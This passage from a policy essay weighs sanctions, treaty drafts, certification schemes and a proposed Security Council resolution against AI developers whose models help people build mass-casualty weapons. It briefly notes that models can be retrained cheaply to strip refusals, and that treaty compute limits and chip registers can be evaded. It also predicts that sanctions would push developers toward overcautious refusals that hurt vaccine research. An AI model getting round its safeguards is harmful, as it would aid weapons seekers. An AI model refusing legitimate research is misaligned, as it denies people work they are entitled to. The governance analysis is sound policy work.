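The essay puts the number of leading developers in the United States and China at perhaps two dozen. A regulator can watch two dozen companies far more closely than thousands of exporters, so the chance of detecting a violation could be fairly high. But most leading developers are in the two countries least vulnerable to outside pressure. Miller's finding is about states that depended on the United States, so it applies well to a smaller country that hosts a developer or its data centres. It gives little reason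 to think anyone could deter Washington or Beijing in the same way.

Users can find substitutes even faster than developers can. If C's government cuts off the model that helped the five, the next group can subscribe to a different one the same afternoon. Sanctions on one developer therefore constrain users only if its competitors already have comparable safeguards or add them in response.

Sanctions on open-weight models work almost entirely through deterrence, since no later sanction can recall or repair the copies. Miller draws a similar distinction for nuclear programmes, between those that states have not started and those under way, although publishing weights takes minutes rather than years. To affect the decision to publish, the government has to state the rule, the test and the penalty beforehand.

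### Hidden test results

Developers supply much of the public evidence about dangerous models, including Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in. If such reports lead to sanctions, lawyers will tell companies to write fewer of them. Regulators could then know less about the danger than they do now.

The usual reply is to reduce the fine for developers that report their own breaches. Suppose that reporting a breach raises the chance of punishment from 20% to 60%. A $1.5 billion fine then has an expected cost of $0.9 billion for a developer that reports and $0.3 billion for one that keeps quiet. For reporting to cost less, the fine for self-reported breaches would have to be below $0.5 billion. OFAC generally halves the starting penalty for companies that disclose their own violations, but halving the fine in this example would still leave reporting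 with an expected cost of $0.45 billion. The government could instead raise the fine for concealed breaches above $4.5 billion, or combine a smaller increase with a discount for reporting.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar system for AI could protect a developer from penalties if it promptly reports a new way around its safeguards. It would not help with a developer that avoids testing its safeguards, so the law also has to require those tests and let outsiders repeat some of them.

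### Sanctions against rivals only

Governments often punish rivals for conduct they excuse in friends. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its secret uranium enrichment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help and resumed the aid. From 1985 to 1989 presidents certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, as a new law required. They stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

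Favouritism of this kind weakens the incentive to comply. An American developer that expects Washington to protect it from foreign sanctions, and expects no penalty at home, can treat its chance of punishment as close to zero. A Chinese developer that expects to be listed however careful it is has no reason to spend money on safeguards to avoid being listed. Favouritism can also damage the institution that imposes the sanctions. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found harm to the Security Council's legitimacy and authority in 31% of the sanctions episodes it studied.

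Laws against ordinary crime can deter the people they reach even when enforcement is uneven. This argument is weaker for AI bans because the companies a government favours may have the most capable models. A government would be more convincing if it applied the same published test to its own developers first and let independent experts judge the technical evidence. Other governments might still suspect its motives, but they could check whether a domestic company with similar test results had faced similar penalties.

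### Harm to research

Sanctions often affect people they were not meant to punish, because banks and suppliers avoid anything that might be risky. Eckert describes how Libyan students in the United States and Canada had their bank accounts frozen in 2011 because of UN sanctions on Libya's government. Charities have also lost access to banks in Somalia and Sudan, where people most needed aid.

Scientific bodies react in the same way. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rule. A university might similarly forbid its biologists to use a sanctioned AI developer's models, or refuse to work with the developer's former employees. Developers that feared sanctions would also make their models refuse more questions,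 including questions from people working on vaccines.

Governments can limit this harm by publishing general licences on the same day as the sanctions that clearly allow peer review, safety testing and the continued use of existing medical tools. The model clause's exception for peaceful work would also help. Even with both measures, some university lawyers would still be wary, so some legitimate research would suffer. That loss is easier to accept when a sanction removes one dangerous service than when it cuts off a whole company.

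### Retaliation

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The others lead organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. Less than three weeks earlier, the EU had fined the social network X €120 million under the Act.

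Visa bans are retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, so the United States did not have to show that Europe had broken any rule. The bans penalize individuals and cost the EU's economy nothing. An official who orders an American developer to withdraw a model might now expect to be barred from the United States, and so might a researcher whose evidence supports the order.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted in June 2021, lets Beijing retaliate against people and organisations that help to draft, decide on or carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory. The government can refuse them visas, freeze their property in China, ban dealings with them, and extend these penalties to their close relatives and senior managers. The law also forbids anyone to carry out such measures, and lets Chinese companies sue those who do. A European chip supplier with a factory in China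 might therefore have to break either European or Chinese law. The EU has had a similar statute since 1996, which forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

Retaliation can succeed even when the original sanctions did not. China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare earths, according to the China Focus essay, and in October 2025 it announced much broader limits on exporting them. It suspended most of the new limits the following month. In return, the United States suspended for a year its rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

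Governments can prepare for retaliation by finding other suppliers before they act, compensating companies that are hurt, and acting together, perhaps with agreed trade penalties, so that no single country takes all the retaliation. A narrow ban also makes retaliation more awkward, because China would be reluctant to defend a company that had knowingly sold help with a pathogen. China could still deny that the company had done so, as it did with Moonshot. Denial would be harder if China had helped produce the expert finding, but it would probably take part only if the same experts could also examine American developers.

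## Proposed agreements that tie a ban to sanctions

Governments can bear retaliation more easily if they share it, and a few researchers have drafted agreements that would let them do so. Most of the drafts are meant to stop companies and states from building extremely powerful AI, and cover AI help with weapons only as a side issue. They differ on what they ban, who detects a breach, who rules on it, what the penalty is and how the penalty ends.

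### A halt run by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and fear that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Their treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

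The draft limits computing as a substitute for limiting what models can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs of more than 10^22. It also restricts research into training methods that need less computing, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. A developer that exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent.

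Inspectors would look mainly for chips. Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and keep it in a monitored facility. A technical body would collect the declarations, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would check them independently. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If the treaty's Executive Council ordered an inspection, a country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours.

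The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it was in breach, much as a permanent member can veto Security Council sanctions against itself. The Council could act more easily against other states by demanding more monitoring, making them give up chips or calling for sanctions.

The last stage of enforcement doesn't need the Council's approval. If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, any member may, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, again by consensus. The United States could therefore bomb a Chinese data centre without China's consent, even though the Council would need that consent to call for joint sanctions on China.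 The United States could impose its own sanctions first, but it doesn't need a treaty to do that.

The agreement has no end date. A member may leave after giving 12 months' notice and removing or disabling its large chip clusters, but the others may still attack it if it resumes the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty and suggest building up to it in stages.

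### Pressure on states that stay outside

If only some countries ban the research, it can move to the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that researchers may emigrate, that member states may secretly move banned research to non-members, and that firms in non-member states may undercut firms that bear the cost of complying. It proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members and refuse to sell them chips. Members would also forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. Countries that join would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses.

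This pressure depends on the narrow supply chain for chips. MIRI points to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and to high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea is an awkward choice because, as Scher and colleagues concede, it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

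Middle powers could also form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Its members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, then escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. But the most important outsiders would be the United States and China. Miller found that the threat of sanctions deters states that depend on the country making it, whereas many coalition members would depend on those two countries for trade or military protection.

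### Certified countries and an international agency

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An international organisation would check whether a state's oversight of civilian AI meets common standards. Other states could then refuse to import an uncertified country's goods if AI was used to produce them, and stop selling that country specialised chips.

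Aviation already has a similar system. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, although the agency had not accused any of them of being unsafe. The restriction gave the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator, which is the effect Trager and colleagues hope for, but it also means a careful company suffers for its government's failings.

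*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have a few red lines, mainly against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI that nobody can control or contain. States would also have to prevent the use of any AI system that investigators cannot trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies, and the gravest cases could go to the Security Council. Countries without advanced AI would accept limits in return for a share of its benefits, as non-nuclear states did with nuclear technology.

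| Proposal | What it bans | Who finds a breach | Who decides | Penalty | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and related research | A technical body, American and Chinese intelligence, whistleblowers | The US and China by consensus; any member for a last-resort attack | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes | No end date; 12 months' notice to leave |
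| Middle-power coalition | Development of superintelligence | Inspectors, under a system like the one above | The coalition | Trade limits, rising to complete isolation | Pressure stops when the outsider joins |
| Trager and colleagues | Oversight of AI below a common standard | An organisation that checks countries | The organisation certifies; each state restricts trade | Loss of AI-related exports and of chips | The country earns its certificate |
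| Chesterman | Autonomous weapons, uncontrollable AI and untraceable AI | The agency and national authorities | A board of member states; the Security Council in emergencies | National penalties or Security Council measures | Periodic reviews of the limits |

None of the four proposals is mainly about misuse by customers. Two would ban the development of a kind of AI, and Trager and colleagues would hold governments to a standard of supervision. Chesterman's red line on weapons concerns those that AI controls, not AI that helps someone design a pathogen.

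### How an agreement should end

An agreement can end for everyone, a single state can leave it, or other members can lift a penalty while the rule stays in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers the first two, which earlier proposals mostly neglected. It surveys eight treaty regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None specifies what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave.

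A limit on computing also blocks useful AI, so it needs a condition for loosening once the danger has passed. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave members and whether they have a precedent. These criteria conflict. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't track the risk, while progress in safety research tracks it better but is hard to measure.

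Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members cannot agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. A longer notice period could let a non-member catch up while members were still bound. Scher and colleagues want a year's notice because they expect a departing state to hand over or disable its chips.

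Near the end of the paper, Finke suggests that a restriction may need no condition for relaxing it if it targets the danger directly, rather than through a proxy such as a computing limit. Help with a mass-casualty weapon does not become acceptable when safety research improves, so a ban on giving it can be permanent. Only the tests and precautions that accompany the ban need regular revision.

The Biological Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw with three months' notice and a statement to the Security Council, but no member ever has. A government would have even more trouble justifying withdrawal from a ban on arming terrorists. The agreement should still require a departing state to preserve evidence and answer questions about help its companies gave while it was a member, so that it cannot escape an investigation by withdrawing.

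### Narrowing the proposals to help with weapons

Governments would probably accept a ban on weapons assistance more readily than a halt on AI development. Chesterman observes that countries cooperate most easily when a goal is "both narrow and shared", and contrasts their success in protecting the ozone layer with their record on climate change. Existing law also helps. Schwab and colleagues found that national AI prohibitions cluster where the law already forbids the underlying conduct, names who is bound and provides a way to enforce it. A legislature can then amend that law to cover AI, whereas a capability ban has no earlier law to build on. Most of their examples concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights, but helping with chemical and biological weapons is also already illegal in many places.

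The narrow ban is much harder to police. Scher and colleagues say it is far easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Large training runs need thousands of chips, and they think intelligence services can probably find data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s. But their draft exempts clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. China's DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, needs about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a weapons project could run a model of that size on an exempt cluster without declaring anything.

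Retraining a model to remove its refusals would also take too little computing to reach the draft's limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Retraining a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, more than enough to remove refusals, therefore takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. Under the draft, monitoring would start at about 2,400 times that amount.

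Inspectors would therefore have to examine conversations instead of chips. Counting chips reveals little about a company's customers, but inspectors cannot judge whether a model helped a terrorist without reading what the terrorist asked. Companies already scan conversations for signs of weapons work, though Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how complete this monitoring is. Some governments might sign the narrow ban partly because others could not check their compliance, which was also one attraction of the Biological Weapons Convention.

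The four proposals would change in different ways. The superintelligence treaty would lose its training limits and chip registers and would forbid critical help, as in the model clause. Its 24-hour inspections would be well suited to securing a developer's logs before someone deletes them, and its asylum for whistleblowers would be even more valuable. The treaty would have to drop its provision for military strikes, because bombing a data centre over a weak filter would be far out of proportion.

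A middle-power coalition could block a specific service that sells help with weapons, along with payments to it. Refusing to sell chips to the supplier's country would do less, because the supplier already has a working model and needs few chips to run it. The coalition would also have less reason to isolate the country's whole economy, since most non-members would dislike the service too.

The change might weaken certification least. Inspectors would ask whether a country has a law against the help, a body that can test models and a record of investigating warnings, all of which are fairly easy to check from outside. But a certificate would not prove that nobody in the country had given the help, and the breach in the hypothetical case could have happened in a country that inspectors had rated highly.

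Chesterman's agency could require states to report emergencies. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments agreed to notify countries that a release of radiation might affect. A similar rule would require A to tell C as soon as the developer discovered what the five were doing. Chesterman's demand that every AI system be traceable to a company or person would also help investigators, except with open-weight models. A developer can put a digital signature in an open-weight model's file, but anyone who alters the file may be able to remove the signature.

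### A Security Council resolution on AI help

A narrower route avoids a treaty altogether. The Security Council could pass a companion to Resolution 1540 that names AI explicitly and gives states a deadline for answering accusations. Its core might read:

> 1. Every state shall make it a crime to knowingly use or supply an AI system to help a non-state actor obtain a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.
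> 2. Every state shall require developers and deployers to take reasonable precautions against giving such help, and to preserve any conversation that their safety systems identify as a serious warning.
> 3. A state that receives evidence of such help from another state shall secure the relevant records at once and reply within 30 days.
> 4. A panel of experts shall report to the Council on any state that fails to reply or to investigate.

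The resolution would bind all UN members without ratification. National police and courts would punish offending companies and individuals, while the Council would decide whether to sanction a state that refused to act. The duties would last until the Council ended them, so no state could withdraw. A permanent member could veto their repeal. An annual review could update the meaning of "reasonable precautions" without renegotiating the rest of the resolution.

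In the hypothetical case, C would send A the questions found on the seized laptop. A would have to secure the developer's records and explain within a month what it had done. The developer would not have committed the crime in paragraph 1, because it had never heard of the five, but A's regulator could still penalise it for poor precautions. If A ignored the request, every other government would have a dated and documented refusal, which is much better evidence than a suspicion about a company's filters.

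The major powers could accept paragraphs 1 and 2 without giving up anything they say they want. They are less likely to accept paragraph 4. Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea, Russia and China blocked the one on Iran, and the United States objects to international control of AI. Without the panel in paragraph 4, each state would in effect report on itself.

Captured regulators are therefore the most serious problem with this route. Chesterman describes capture as officials coming to identify with the industry they supervise and losing their independence. A country with only one or two successful AI companies has an obvious incentive to protect them. Local officials can also thwart a well-meaning national government. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors.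 They changed their behaviour when Beijing sent its own inspectors, but national governments have no such authority above them.

Two measures would make it harder to hide a sham investigation. The Council could ask for separate assessments of whether a country's laws exist and how well they work, as the Financial Action Task Force has done since 2013 when rating countries' controls on money laundering. It could also let the accusing state's experts question the regulator, much as international nuclear inspectors work alongside China's own nuclear authorities. Neither measure would let anyone punish a permanent member for conducting a sham investigation, so the resolution would work best for smaller countries that host data centres or deployers.

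### Matching criteria for blacklists

A group of governments could instead write the same grounds for listing a company into their own sanctions laws. The nearest model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on lists of sensitive goods and each country controls its own exports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would apply this method to AI chips, with national agencies granting or refusing licences according to the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. Matching listing criteria would apply it to the conduct of developers:

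> A member may list a company that knowingly gave critical help with a mass-casualty weapon, or that learned how users could obtain such help and failed to stop it within 30 days. It may also list a company that published a model although reasonable tests would have shown that the model gave such help. Experts from at least two other members first examine the evidence, but in an emergency a member may act at once and show them the evidence within 30 days. The first penalty applies only to the dangerous service. If the company does not fix the service within six months, members may stop selling the company chips. The listing ends when the service passes a published test, or after two years unless new evidence justifies renewing it.

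Each government would keep the final decision on a listing, so one reluctant member could not stop the rest. The experts' report would help European governments defend a listing in court, where secret accusations from the US government would probably fail. Under the 30-day rule, a company that closed the loophole in time would avoid a listing, and the developer in the hypothetical case might well close it after C's warning. For open-weight models, paragraph 2 treats the decision to publish as the relevant moment.

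Governments have coordinated in this way before. The United States, Canada, Britain and the EU have separate laws that let them sanction people for serious human rights abuses. On 22 March 2021 all four used such powers against Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Their lists did not fully match. The United States had already sanctioned Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party leader, but the EU did not. China announced sanctions on European politicians and researchers the same day. Governments that agree on criteria may therefore still choose different targets, and they may face retaliation even when they act together.

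The members would also have to keep their laws aligned. Wassenaar works by consensus and includes Russia, so it has been hard to add new technology since the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2024 the United States imposed export controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment without waiting for the group. It waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A group with matching AI criteria could offer a similar reward, such as easier access to chips for countries that adopt the text.

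States that stay outside this plan weaken it. A supplier that the group had listed could move to a country that tolerates it and take payment in cryptocurrency. It might even do better there, since customers who want a model without refusals would know where to look. MIRI worries that firms outside an agreement will undercut those inside. That danger is smaller for a weapons ban, because an ordinary developer loses little business by refusing to help terrorists, but the few companies that would gain by leaving are the ones the group most wants to stop.

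A small group would still have considerable power if it included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU, because together they control nearly every step in making advanced chips. A sanctioned company could keep running its present model but would struggle to train the next one. The group's power would fade as China's own chip industry improved, and a Chinese company that Beijing protected would be least affected.

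China could adopt the same criteria without joining the group or accepting its decisions. It drafted its own rules against foreign trade-secret theft a week after the American sanctions of October 2026, so it is willing to copy a legal tool it dislikes. Two rival blocs using the same test could at least list the same supplier when the evidence was clear, though they would be much less likely to if the supplier were a leading company from one of them.
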